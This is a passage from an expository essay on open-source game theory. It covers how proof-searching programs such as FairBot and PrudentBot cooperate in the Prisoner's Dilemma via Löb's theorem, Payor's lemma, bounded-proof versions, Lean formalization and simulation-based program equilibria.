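| What the market sells | Shares in every sentence | Control over one decision |
| Work besides running the participants | A search for prices that are safe in all worlds | Finding the largest bid |
| How rejected actions get a test | Only through added exploration | A hypothesis saves up and outbids the others |
| What the agent believes | Probabilities for all sentences, consistent in the limit | An estimate of its own next reward |

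The auction takes much less computation than the market because a bid doesn't have to agree with anything else. The market maker needs a fixed point because the price of a sentence has to fit the prices of all related sentences and the orders of all traders. But the prices are useful for more than one purpose. When an agent with a logical inductor meets a new kind of decision, it already has probabilities for the facts involved. The auction only tracks which advisers have kept their promises, so an agent that uses it depends on one of them being good at the new task too. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that a logical inductor with pseudorandom exploration could serve as a component of an agent that meets their criterion. They leave open whether a stronger version of the criterion could also make an agent's estimates consistent with one another, as an inductor's prices are in the limit.

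## Agents that cooperate by proving things about each other

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, causal agents with a reflective oracle always defect, and nobody has shown that the agents produced by an auction would cooperate. But programs that read each other's source code and prove theorems about it can cooperate without letting any opponent exploit them.

### Programs that recognise their own copies

In the 1960s, the game theorist Anatol Rapoport argued that two rational players who know everything about their situation should cooperate, because they face the same problem and will therefore make the same choice. Douglas Hofstadter later called this superrationality. A sceptic can reply that similar players don't have to choose alike.

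In program games, the players submit programs that read each other's source code, so they can rely on something they can check instead of this assumed similarity. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) traces such games back to Preston McAfee (1984) and J. V. Howard (1988). Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) define it in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* as a pair of programs such that neither player could earn more by submitting a different one.

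The simplest cooperative example is CliqueBot, which obtains its own source code by quining and cooperates if and only if the opponent's source code is identical. With the same payoffs as before, two CliqueBots earn 2/3 each. CliqueBot defects against any other program, so a player who switches to one earns at most 1/3, which makes two CliqueBots an equilibrium. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium.

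Two copies of CliqueBot stop cooperating if somebody adds a comment to the code of one. Critch (2016) calls program equality "a fragile condition" for this reason. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of other programs to cooperate with, but would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it.

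### A program that searches for a proof

FairBot chooses its move based on what its opponent does, not how the opponent's code is written. Given the source code of a program X, FairBot searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that X cooperates with FairBot. It cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. In 2010, Vladimir Slepnev proposed a version that limits the length of proofs. The version without a limit is mathematically simpler but can't be run.

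FairBot is unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. This holds as long as arithmetic proves only true statements about what programs do. FairBot therefore defects against DefectBot, which always defects, and it cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates.

By Löb's theorem, FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself. This is harder to see because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. If both copies cooperate, there may be a proof of this, and each is right to cooperate. If both defect, there is no proof that either cooperates, and each is right to defect.

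### Löb's theorem in nine steps

Logicians write ⊢ φ for "arithmetic proves φ". Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, stresses how this differs from □φ. The first is a claim that we make about arithmetic from outside, while □φ is a sentence of arithmetic that can appear inside a proof. Three conditions connect them:

- Necessitation: if ⊢ φ, then ⊢ □φ. Arithmetic can check any proof that we can write down.
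- Distribution: ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Putting a proof of φ → ψ together with a proof of φ gives a proof of ψ, and arithmetic can prove this.
- Internal necessitation: ⊢ □φ → □□φ. Arithmetic can prove that whatever is provable is provably provable.

Now take any sentence C with ⊢ □C → C. The diagonal lemma provides a sentence Ψ that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then C", so that ⊢ Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → C). The theorem follows in nine steps:

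1. ⊢ Ψ → (□Ψ → C), which is half of the definition of Ψ.
2. ⊢ □Ψ → □(□Ψ → C), from step 1 by necessitation and distribution.
3. ⊢ □Ψ → (□□Ψ → □C), from step 2 by distribution.
4. ⊢ □Ψ → □□Ψ, by internal necessitation.
5. ⊢ □Ψ → □C, from steps 3 and 4.
6. ⊢ □Ψ → C, from step 5 and the assumption that ⊢ □C → C.
7. ⊢ Ψ, from step 6 and the other half of the definition.
8. ⊢ □Ψ, from step 7 by necessitation.
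9. ⊢ C, from steps 6 and 8.

The first five steps hold for every sentence C, true or false, and only step 6 uses the assumption. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) retells the argument with "the agents will cooperate" as C. If the agents could verify Ψ, they could also verify that they will cooperate, which would make them cooperate. So Ψ is true. This argument is itself a proof of Ψ, so the agents can verify Ψ, and they cooperate.

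### FairBot against FairBot

Let p be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If arithmetic proves p, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates. This implication is itself provable in arithmetic from FairBot's source code, so ⊢ □p → p, and Löb's theorem gives ⊢ p. Both copies therefore find a proof of p and cooperate.

The argument also works for programs that aren't copies of each other. Suppose two people write FairBot in different programming languages. Let A be the sentence that the first program cooperates with the second, and B the sentence that the second cooperates with the first. It follows from the source code that ⊢ □B → A and ⊢ □A → B. A proof of "A and B" gives a proof of each half, so arithmetic can show that if "A and B" is provable, then A and B are true. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves "A and B".

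Barasz and colleagues show that the programs don't need to use the same formal system. It is enough for both systems to prove everything that ordinary arithmetic proves, because the proof above uses nothing more. One FairBot could search for proofs in arithmetic plus the axiom "arithmetic is consistent", and the other in arithmetic plus the axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent". The two would still cooperate, even though their axioms contradict each other. This requirement is much weaker than a shared reflective oracle.

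### Why there is no infinite regress

Two FairBots need not get stuck, each waiting for a proof about the other. Duclaux and colleagues describe why one might expect them to. A proof of cooperation would seem to have to show that the program proves that the program proves, and so on without end, which no finite proof can contain.

Two programs that simulated each other would never finish, but a proof about a search doesn't have to carry out the search. It needs only the fact that a successful search leads to cooperation, which is one line of the source code. The self-reference is in Ψ, which is a finite sentence for the same reason that a quine is a finite program.

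Mutual defection has no such proof. To prove that FairBot defects, arithmetic would have to prove that no proof of the opponent's cooperation exists. An inconsistent system proves everything, so proving that any statement is unprovable also proves consistency, and Gödel's second theorem rules out such a proof. LaVictoire's post *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, about the paper of the same name, gives this as the reason cooperation and defection aren't symmetrical here.

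The result depends on which proof the programs search for, not on the payoffs, which appear nowhere in FairBot's code. The mirror image of FairBot defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and cooperates otherwise. By the same argument, two of these programs defect against each other, so the designer has to know which outcome the program should try to prove.

### Modal agents

FairBot is one of a class of agents that Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent cooperates if and only if a particular formula is true. The formula may refer to the opponent's choice against the agent itself and to the opponent's choices against simpler modal agents, such as DefectBot. Each of these references must be inside a □, so the agent's choice depends only on what is provable about its opponent. FairBot's formula is □(X cooperates with FairBot), where X is the opponent.

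A modal agent acts the same way toward two opponents that provably always make the same choices. CliqueBot treats a reformatted copy of itself differently from an exact one, so it is not a modal agent.

When two modal agents meet, each one's choice depends on what is provable about the other's. Substituting one formula into the other leaves a single sentence p that is equivalent to some formula φ(p) about itself. By the fixed-point theorem of provability logic, if every p in φ(p) stands inside a □, then there is a sentence ψ that doesn't mention p and satisfies ψ ↔ φ(ψ). Any two solutions are provably equivalent. Some well-known examples:

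| What p says about itself | What p is equivalent to |
|---|---|
| p is provable | A truism such as 0 = 0 |
| p is not provable | Arithmetic is consistent |
| The negation of p is provable | Arithmetic is inconsistent |
| If p is provable, then C | If C is provable, then C |

The first row is FairBot against itself, and the last is the sentence Ψ from the proof of Löb's theorem. A sentence that asserts its own provability has only one solution, whereas the machine that outputs whatever a reflective oracle predicts it will output has three consistent solutions, so somebody has to pick one.

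### Computing the outcome level by level

We can find the outcome of a match by working out each player's move at levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. A statement □φ is true at a level if φ is true at all lower levels. "And", "or" and "not" work as usual within a level. Level 0 has no levels below it, so every □φ is true there, as though arithmetic were inconsistent and proved everything.

These levels are a simple case of Kripke semantics, which interprets modal logic through possible worlds. Let PA be Peano arithmetic, PA+1 the system that adds the axiom "PA is consistent", and PA+2 the system that also adds "PA+1 is consistent". For the sentences that describe matches between modal agents,

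- PA proves the sentence if and only if it is true at every level;
- PA+1 proves it if and only if it is true at every level from 1 up, and PA+2 if and only if it is true at every level from 2 up.

If all these systems are sound, the players' actual moves are the ones that stay the same at all sufficiently high levels. Because each reference to an opponent is inside a □, the moves at each level depend only on the levels below, so we can calculate them in order without circularity. Two FairBots cooperate at level 0, so they cooperate at level 1, and so on.

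The same method shows what happens to the contradiction in Matching Pennies. Suppose Even plays heads if it can prove that Odd plays heads, and tails otherwise. Odd plays heads if it can prove that Even plays tails, and tails otherwise. At level 0 both play heads. At level 1 Even still plays heads, but Odd switches to tails, because Even played heads at level 0. From level 2 on, both play tails.

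Even wins. Odd could have won by playing heads, but PA can't prove the true statement that Even plays tails. The two players could not both predict each other perfectly, and here Odd is the one without a proof. Giving Odd a stronger system doesn't help. If Odd searches for proofs in PA+2, Even's switch to tails moves up to level 4, and Even still wins.

### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets only 2/3, when defecting would earn 1. Barasz and colleagues argue that many things in the world are CooperateBots without being people, so cooperating with a CooperateBot isn't necessarily a matter of decency. In their example, someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The virus could mutate and make its host much sicker, but it doesn't, whatever the host decides, so it formally cooperates even though nobody owes it anything in return.

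PrudentBot cooperates with X if and only if it finds two proofs:

- a proof in PA that X cooperates with PrudentBot;
- a proof in PA+1 that X defects against DefectBot.

The second proof shows that X doesn't cooperate with everybody. According to LaVictoire, the researchers found PrudentBot only after two of them had written a program to compute the outcomes of matches. Here are four moves worked out level by level, where C is cooperation and D is defection:

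| Level | FairBot against DefectBot | FairBot against PrudentBot | PrudentBot against FairBot | PrudentBot against CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | C | C |
| 1 | D | C | C | C |
| 2 | D | C | C | D |
| 3 and above | D | C | C | D |

FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA proved a falsehood, which happens only at level 0. PA+1 excludes level 0, so it proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot and PrudentBot can therefore cooperate at every level. CooperateBot cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot's search in PA+1 succeeds only at levels 0 and 1. PrudentBot actually defects against CooperateBot, and PA+2 is the first system that proves this.

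The table also shows why PrudentBot needs PA+1. If PrudentBot looked for both proofs in PA, the C at the top of the DefectBot column would make it defect against FairBot at level 1. FairBot would then defect from level 2 on, and the two would no longer cooperate. PrudentBot would also stop cooperating with itself.

An agent needs some test like checking its opponent against DefectBot if it is to defect against CooperateBot while provably cooperating with FairBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that if an agent considers only how its opponent responds to the agent itself, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, then the agent also cooperates with CooperateBot. This is because PA can then prove that FairBot cooperates too, which makes FairBot indistinguishable from CooperateBot in that one match.

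### The cost of running the agents and of predicting them

The FairBot described above cannot be written as a program, because against DefectBot its proof search would run forever and it would never defect. *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3* raises this as the main complaint about the paper, whose agents are mathematical functions defined by conditions on their behaviour, not algorithms. A real FairBot has to limit its search to proofs up to some maximum length. This changes the argument, because Löb's theorem as proved above does not account for proof length.

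Predicting the outcome of a match takes much less computation than playing it. Barasz and colleagues explain that Kripke semantics gives an algorithm for this, but they don't state its running time, which can be bounded by looking at how the levels work. Each □ in the formulas is true at level 0 and can change from true to false as the level rises, but never back. If nothing changes from one level to the next, nothing changes at any later level. With N boxes, all moves are therefore final by level N, and finding the moves at each level takes one pass through the formulas.

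With 1,000 boxes and 10,000 symbols in total, that is about ten million small steps, which a laptop can do in a second or so. Formulas that mention simpler agents require extra matches, at most one for each ordered pair of the agents involved, but the time is still polynomial in the length of the formulas. This is easier than provability logic in general, where deciding whether a formula with free variables is a theorem is PSPACE-complete.

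So anyone who has the two formulas can compute in polynomial time what the agents themselves could find out only through an endless search. But no general method can determine from a program's source code which formula describes its behaviour, or whether any does.

### Cooperation without Löb's theorem

James Payor found a lemma that leads to the same kind of cooperation by a shorter route. It states that if ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x. Andrew Critch published it in 2023 in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, and his *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* gives a reading in words. Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". Then □x → x says that the group is trustworthy, in the sense that if it verifies that it will cooperate, it does. The assumption is that the group cooperates if it can verify that it is trustworthy. The proof takes six steps:

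1. ⊢ x → (□x → x), which is true whatever x says.
2. ⊢ □x → □(□x → x), from step 1 by necessitation and distribution.
3. ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. ⊢ □x → x, from steps 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ □(□x → x), from step 4 by necessitation.
6. ⊢ x, from steps 3 and 5.

To apply this to a group of three, let each agent use its own formal system, and let □x now mean that all three systems prove x. Each agent cooperates if its own system proves □x → x, so if all three systems prove □x → x, all three agents cooperate. This is the lemma's assumption, so the lemma implies that everyone cooperates. Critch counts about 6 lines of logic for this proof, compared with about 18 for one that starts by deriving Löb's theorem.

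A group that follows Critch's rule cooperates in exactly the same cases as a group that simply looks for a proof that everyone cooperates. The two conditions are equivalent in arithmetic, because □x implies □(□x → x) by Step 2, and Löb's theorem gives the converse. *Comparing Payor & Löb* makes the same point, calling □x belief and □(□x → x) trust, when it says that both theorems give conditions equivalent to belief.

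The improvement is in the proof, which needs neither the self-referential sentence Ψ nor internal necessitation. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out that the lemma therefore holds in every normal modal logic, including many where Löb's theorem fails. This has raised hopes of a version for agents that assign probabilities to each other's choices instead of proving them. LessWrong's reference page *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still describes such a version as a possibility.

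Payor also had a philosophical motive. In the discussion of Critch's post, he objects that Löb's theorem models decisions poorly, because he wants agents to cooperate after seeing how their choice affects the opponent. His two-player agent A cooperates with B if it can prove "if A provably cooperates, then B cooperates", or □(□A → B). This looks more like a choice. However, an "if … then" statement in arithmetic is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so a commenter worried that an agent would cooperate whenever it proved that its own cooperation was unprovable. By Gödel's second theorem, no consistent system that includes arithmetic can prove this.

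The agent is also unexploitable. If A cooperates, it provably does so, by internal necessitation. Distribution then turns □(□A → B) into □B, so B provably cooperates. Conversely, if B provably cooperates, A cooperates too, because □B implies □(□A → B). Payor's agent therefore cooperates exactly when □B holds, which is FairBot's rule. The lemma gives a more attractive explanation for the same behaviour, but I don't think it settles whether the behaviour counts as choosing.

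### No agent is best against everyone

PrudentBot does better than FairBot against CooperateBot, but no program does best against every opponent. For any program X, there is an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. There is still no best program when all the programs are modal agents, because whenever two of them behave differently against some modal agent, another modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. For example, TrollBot cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. It therefore cooperates with CooperateBot, which is exploitable, and defects against PrudentBot.

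Barasz and colleagues reply that nobody should expect to meet a TrollBot in practice. That seems fair, but two of their other examples don't depend on a perverse opponent.

JustBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Because JustBot checks how X treats FairBot instead of how X treats JustBot, an ordinary program can exploit it by cooperating with FairBot's exact source code and defecting against everything else. No modal agent can exploit JustBot this way, because JustBot and FairBot provably make the same choices.

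WaitFairBot is a version of FairBot with a delay K. It defects at every level up to K, like DefectBot, and only then looks for a proof of cooperation, ignoring all levels below K. For any modal agent that defects against DefectBot, we can choose K high enough that this defection is already final. WaitFairBot has only defected before level K, so the agent defects at level K. WaitFairBot takes this defection into account at every later level, so it never cooperates with the agent, although it would have cooperated with CooperateBot.

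### Missing proofs and competing agreements

An agent that relies on proofs can also misjudge an opponent that is hard to prove things about. For example, a program that cooperates if and only if PA is consistent will cooperate with everyone, but PA can't prove this, so FairBot defects and exploits it by accident.

In the comments on LaVictoire's post, one reader suggested cooperating with very complicated opponents when the search for a proof fails. LaVictoire rejected this because it would reward programs for making themselves unreadable and then defecting. A sophisticated program can still let its opponents prove how it will treat them. For example, LaVictoire describes a variant of FairBot that searches for proofs in stronger and stronger systems but acts as soon as it finds one. FairBot and PrudentBot can both prove that this variant will cooperate with them, even though they can't predict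 what it does against every opponent.

Games with several possible agreements are harder. The Prisoner's Dilemma has one obvious outcome to search for, but Barasz and colleagues note that in other games, the natural counterparts of FairBot only turn the original game into a coordination or bargaining game. When three players must divide a prize by majority vote, it isn't clear what the programs should try to prove.

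Suppose that Ann and Ben still want to meet, but Ann now prefers the café and Ben the station. Ann's program first looks for a proof that Ben will go to the café, then for a proof that he will go to the station. Ben's program checks for the same places in the opposite order. Each program goes to the first place where it can prove the other will be, and stays at home if it finds neither proof. At level 0, Ann goes to the café and Ben to the station. At level 1, each goes to the other's favourite. From level 2 on, neither program finds a proof it can use, so both stay at home. If both programs check the café first, they meet there, but this requires Ben's programmer to accept Ann's preference in advance.

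## Proof search with limited resources

Löb's theorem implies that FairBot cooperates with its copy, but FairBot's search can go on forever. FairBot_k searches only proofs of at most k characters and defects if it finds none, so it always halts. Two copies of FairBot_k cooperate only if the proof they need fits into k characters. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists whether the two copies would cooperate. None got it right at first. They either expected both searches to reach the limit without finding a proof or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

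### Why Löb's theorem fails at a fixed length

Löb's theorem fails if □ is replaced by □ₖ, which counts only proofs of at most k characters. A system can prove □ₖφ → φ without proving φ. For example, let φ be 0 = 1. Only finitely many strings have at most k characters, so a consistent system can check each one and prove that none is a proof of 0 = 1. The system therefore proves □ₖ(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, but it doesn't prove 0 = 1. A similar check yields □ₖφ → φ for any sentence φ and any particular k.

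The nine-step proof from the previous section breaks down under a length limit because it turns a proof of the self-referential sentence Ψ into a longer proof of C. The assumption □ₖC → C helps only if this longer proof still has at most k characters.

Critch solves this by letting k vary. He considers a statement p(k) for each number k and requires a single proof of the implication for all k. Checking strings one by one can't provide this, since there are infinitely many values of k. If p(k) were 0 = 1 for every k, the proof would show that no proof of any length ends in a contradiction, and Gödel's second theorem rules out such a proof.

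The logician Pavel Pudlák had already studied proofs of bounded length. Critch writes in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* that he could probably have cited Pudlák for a fairly quick proof, except that these agents often refer to the lengths of the proofs about them.

### The bounded theorem

Critch measures a proof's length in characters, because a single line can be arbitrarily long. His proof system must be able to represent every computable function and to write the number k in about lg k symbols, where lg is the logarithm to base 2. A million then takes about 20 symbols. Proofs may also introduce abbreviations, so a long number has to be written out only once.

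The remaining assumption is about how much longer a proof becomes when the system proves that it exists. Let E be a computable function such that, for every sentence φ, the system proves

□ₙφ → □_E(n) □ₙφ for all n.

So if φ has a proof of at most n characters, the statement "φ has a proof of at most n characters" has a proof of at most E(n) characters. Critch thinks E can be linear in a well-designed system, because checking a line of a proof mostly means comparing strings with earlier lines.

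Now let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. For any constants c and M, f(k) must exceed M · E(c · lg k) once k is large. Below, □_f means provable in at most f(k) characters. The theorem states that if the system proves

□_f p(k) → p(k) for all k,

then there is a threshold k₀ such that the system proves

p(k) for all k > k₀.

If E is linear, f only has to outgrow every multiple of lg k. The function f(k) = k does so easily, since lg k is only about 30 when k is a billion. The journal version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2019), presents the result as one about formal verification software and theorem provers.

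### How the argument keeps within its budget

The proof follows the same route as Löb's and keeps a budget of characters along the way. It uses an intermediate length g(k), which must outgrow lg k while E(g(k)) stays far below f(k). For a linear E and f(k) = k, the square root of k will do. The diagonal lemma, extended to formulas with a parameter, provides a formula Ψ(k) with

Ψ(k) ↔ (□_g Ψ(k) → p(k)).

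A single proof covers this equivalence for all k, and applying it to a particular k takes only a multiple of lg k characters.

1. Suppose Ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. By the equivalence, □_g Ψ(k) → p(k) then has a proof that is longer by a multiple of lg k.
2. On the same supposition, □_g Ψ(k) has a proof of at most E(g(k)) characters.
3. Joined together, these proofs give a proof of p(k) with about g(k) + E(g(k)) characters plus a multiple of lg k. For large k this is less than f(k).
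4. By the theorem's assumption, p(k) follows. The system has now proved □_g Ψ(k) → p(k) for all large k, and this is equivalent to Ψ(k).
5. The proof of step 4 has some fixed length N and covers all large k. Applying it to a particular k gives a proof of Ψ(k) with about 2N + lg k characters, which is less than g(k) for large k. The system can prove this too, so it proves □_g Ψ(k) for all large k.
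6. Steps 4 and 5 give p(k) for all large k.

To illustrate how large k has to be with invented numbers, suppose that N is 100,000, E(n) is 10n and g(k) is the square root of k. Step 5 then requires the square root of k to be above 200,000, so k must be more than 4 × 10¹⁰. Critch proves that a threshold exists but doesn't calculate one.

Let p(k) be the statement "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, FairBot_k finds it and cooperates, and the system can prove this from the source code for all k at once. The theorem therefore applies with f(k) = k, and the two copies cooperate for every k above the threshold. The proof of p(k) is a fixed-length general proof with the number k inserted, so doubling k adds only a few characters. When k is very small, no proof of p(k) fits within k characters, and both copies defect.

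### Opponents with different limits

FairBot_m can also meet FairBot_n, which has a different limit. Any statement about FairBot_n must include the number n, and if n has more digits than m allows, FairBot_m can't write the statement down. Critch therefore lets an agent search proofs of up to k + G(ℓ) characters, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's program. The extra allowance G(ℓ) must exceed 6h(2^ℓ) for some function h that grows faster than E(c · lg k) for every c but more slowly than k. If E is linear, h(k) can be (lg k)², and G(ℓ) = 6ℓ² + 1 is enough. A 1,000-character opponent then adds about six million characters to the limit.

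With this allowance, if any two agents each cooperate whenever they find a proof that the other cooperates, then both cooperate once their limits are above a common threshold.

Critch draws a lesson about causal decision theory from this. No program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates, so the higher payoff from doing so is never available, even when it seems to be. Suppose two FairBots run on computers in separate rooms and print their moves at the same moment. By the time one is about to print, the other has finished its proof, so it may look as though switching to defection would bring the higher payoff without affecting the other's move.

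### A fully specified proof system

Critch's theorem covers every proof system that meets his assumptions. Duclaux and colleagues specify one system in full and verify that the theorem holds for it. They start from Peano arithmetic and add two constants, one for cooperation and one for defection. They also add an axiom that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which is which. They measure the length of a proof by its number of symbols.

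The argument for this system replaces the linear E with a provable bound, a polynomial of degree 16. This is enough because the argument applies E only to lengths that are powers of lg k, and k eventually outgrows every such power. However, the 16th power of lg k is still larger than k when k is 10³², and falls below it only at about 3 × 10³². The true value may be far lower than the bound, but nobody has shown that two FairBots cooperate at any search limit a computer could reach.

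The theorem also corrects a mistake in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. One program in the paper defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and the paper claims that it cooperates with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues show that it defects against everybody once k is large. Any proof that the program defects also proves the condition, because it makes the "if" part false. The program therefore defects if it can prove that it defects, and by Löb's theorem this means that it does defect, whatever the opponent does.

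### FairBot against CupodBot

CupodBot is the reverse of FairBot_k (which Duclaux and colleagues call DupocBot(k)). It cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects. With a limit of 10 characters, CupodBot cooperates even with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, or around 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects.

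The outcome of FairBot_k against CupodBot was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues solved it for their system with a symmetry argument. Exchanging the constants for cooperation and defection throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length, because the axioms treat the two constants alike. The same exchange in FairBot's source code produces CupodBot. Each program's search therefore succeeds exactly when the other's does, and they make opposite moves. If FairBot_k cooperated, it would have proved that CupodBot cooperates, which would be false. So FairBot_k defects and CupodBot cooperates, for every k.

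When search is unlimited, the level-by-level method from the previous section gives the same result from level 1 on. The bounded case needed a new idea because the outcome could have depended on the exact lengths of certain proofs. The symmetry removes that dependence, but it comes from how the system names the two moves. In a system that fixed cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, a proof and its mirror image could differ in length, and the argument would not work without changes.

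### Proving that a search will fail

Many outcomes depend on one program proving that another program's search finds nothing. Such a proof can be longer than any proof the search covers. For example, a program might search for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against its own copy, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. It can't find one, because the system would then have proved a falsehood. So the program defects, but this true statement has no proof of at most k symbols. If the system could always confirm a failed search within the same limit, it would have such a proof.

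CupodTrollBot cooperates with every opponent except CupodBot, which it recognises by searching for a proof that the opponent's code is CupodBot's. Against FairBot_k this search fails, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. But to prove that CupodTrollBot cooperates, FairBot_k must show that CupodTrollBot's search, which has the same limit k, fails. A system with a short contradiction can prove anything, including that FairBot_k is CupodBot, so FairBot_k's proof would also have to rule out short contradictions.

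For each n, the system can prove that it has no contradiction of at most n symbols, because this is a finite check. Harvey Friedman and Pudlák showed that the proof needs at least n^ε symbols for some ε > 0. According to Duclaux and colleagues, nobody knows whether about n symbols are enough. If they aren't, FairBot_k defects against CupodTrollBot because it can't verify CupodTrollBot's cooperation. If FairBot_k does find a proof of that cooperation, both programs cooperate, and about k symbols are enough to rule out contradictions of up to about k symbols. The problem would be easier if CupodTrollBot simply compared the two texts, since a proof about such a comparison is short.

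The same open question about proof lengths affects PrudentBot's test of how its opponent treats DefectBot. With unlimited search, PrudentBot runs this test in a stronger system, but Duclaux and colleagues point out that a bounded agent can only be given a larger limit. Their bounded PrudentBot uses the same limit for all its proof searches. For large k, the answer to the open question determines whether it cooperates with FairBot_k and with its own copy. Among the twelve programs in their main table, they settle 69 of the 78 possible pairings, including each program against itself. For the other nine, they prove which outcome would follow from each possible answer.

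### Checking the theory by machine

These arguments are easy to get wrong, as the mistaken example above shows. Duclaux and colleagues therefore wrote the whole theory in Lean 4, a mathematical proof language in which a small core program checks every step. The code has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems, and it uses only Lean's standard axioms. About 96,000 of the lines are for the polynomial bound.

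Language models wrote most of the code in about two months. Lean's core program checks all of it, so readers don't have to trust whoever or whatever wrote it, but they do have to trust ten definitions and an existing library of mathematical logic. A machine can't check whether the definitions describe the intended programs. Duclaux and colleagues prove how each search ends instead of having Lean play the matches, because carrying out the searches would take far too long.

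### Length, checking and finding

The length limit k stands for three different costs, and the theorems above concern only the length of proofs.

| Cost | FairBot_k against a copy | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the shortest proof | A general proof of fixed length, with k inserted | At most a multiple of lg k |
| Checking a given proof | Compare each line with the rules and earlier lines | Polynomial in the length of the proof |
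| Finding a proof by exhaustive search | Try strings of up to k characters | Exponential in k |

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* assumes a brute-force search, in which an agent generates every string up to the length limit in alphabetical order and checks each one. An alphabet of 64 symbols gives 64¹⁰⁰ = 2⁶⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰, strings of length 100. At 10¹⁸ strings a second, checking them all would take more than 10¹⁵⁰ years. The proof that two FairBots cooperate is certainly longer than 100 characters.

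Searching short strings first saves time only if a proof exists. Against a defector, FairBot_k has to try every string up to the length limit before it can defect, so it spends the most time on opponents it won't cooperate with.

Theorem provers use rules of thumb to decide what to try next, but no method is likely to be fast in every case. The general problem is to decide whether a given sentence φ has a proof of at most k characters. We write k in unary, as a row of k marks, so that the input is at least as long as any such proof. The problem is then in NP, because we can check a proposed proof in polynomial time.

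It is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP, because any method for solving it would also solve the satisfiability problem, which is already that hard. The satisfiability problem asks whether some choice of true and false for its variables makes a logical formula true. We can turn the formula into the arithmetical sentence "there are numbers x₁, …, xₘ, each 0 or 1, that satisfy the formula". If such numbers exist, we can prove the sentence by naming them and working through the formula, which takes a number of characters polynomial in the formula's length. If none exist, the sentence is false, and a sound system cannot prove it. So if we set k to this polynomial, the sentence has a proof of at most k characters exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

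Bounded provability is therefore NP-complete, and a polynomial-time method for it would show that P = NP, which most theorists doubt. Kurt Gödel raised the question in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, before the theory of NP existed. The problem is even harder when the length limit k is written in ordinary digits, because a 31-digit k can allow a proof of 10³⁰ characters.

### Sending the proof along

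A programmer can avoid most of the search by finding a proof in advance and sending it to the opponent with the program, so that the opponent only has to check it. If the proof is 100,000 characters long, the opponent reads those characters instead of trying up to 64¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings, a number with about 180,000 digits.

If FairBot_k treats the supplied proof as a hint and searches as usual when the hint fails, its moves stay the same. It still cooperates if and only if a proof of at most k characters exists, so Critch's theorem still applies. The hint should be separate from the program, since otherwise the proof would be about source code that contains the proof.

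The hint doesn't shorten the search against a defector, because there is no similarly short evidence that a proof doesn't exist. An agent could defect as soon as the hint fails, without searching. It would be fast against every opponent, but it would defect against cooperative programs that came without a proof. It would also be a different program from FairBot_k, so we would need a new theorem to show that two such agents cooperate.

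### Simulating the opponent

Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) avoids proofs. His program works like Jessica Taylor's player from the section on reflective oracles, but runs a simulation instead of using an oracle. It cooperates with some small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the simulated opponent's action. Oesterheld compares this to playing tit-for-tat in a repeated game.

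When the program meets a copy of itself, the simulated copy may start its own simulation, and so on. The chain ends at each level with probability ε, so it eventually ends with probability 1, though its length has no fixed limit. The last copy cooperates and each program above it copies that move, so the original program cooperates too. The average number of nested simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 19 for ε = 0.05. About one run in 170 has at least 100 at this ε.

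The drawback is that a defector sometimes exploits Oesterheld's program. With the payoffs used in earlier sections, a program that always defects against it earns ε + (1 − ε)/3 on average, or about 0.37 for ε = 0.05. Two copies of Oesterheld's program are in equilibrium as long as this is no more than the 2/3 each gets by cooperating, so ε can be at most 1/2. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, for which the limit on ε is 2/3. Reducing ε to 0.01 makes the program harder to exploit but raises the average number of simulations to 99.

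### Three players and the limits of simulation

With three players, each program has two opponents to simulate. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that the obvious extension of the two-player method fails because the simulations may never end. Each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, or 1.9 for ε = 0.05, so ten levels down there are about 600 on average.

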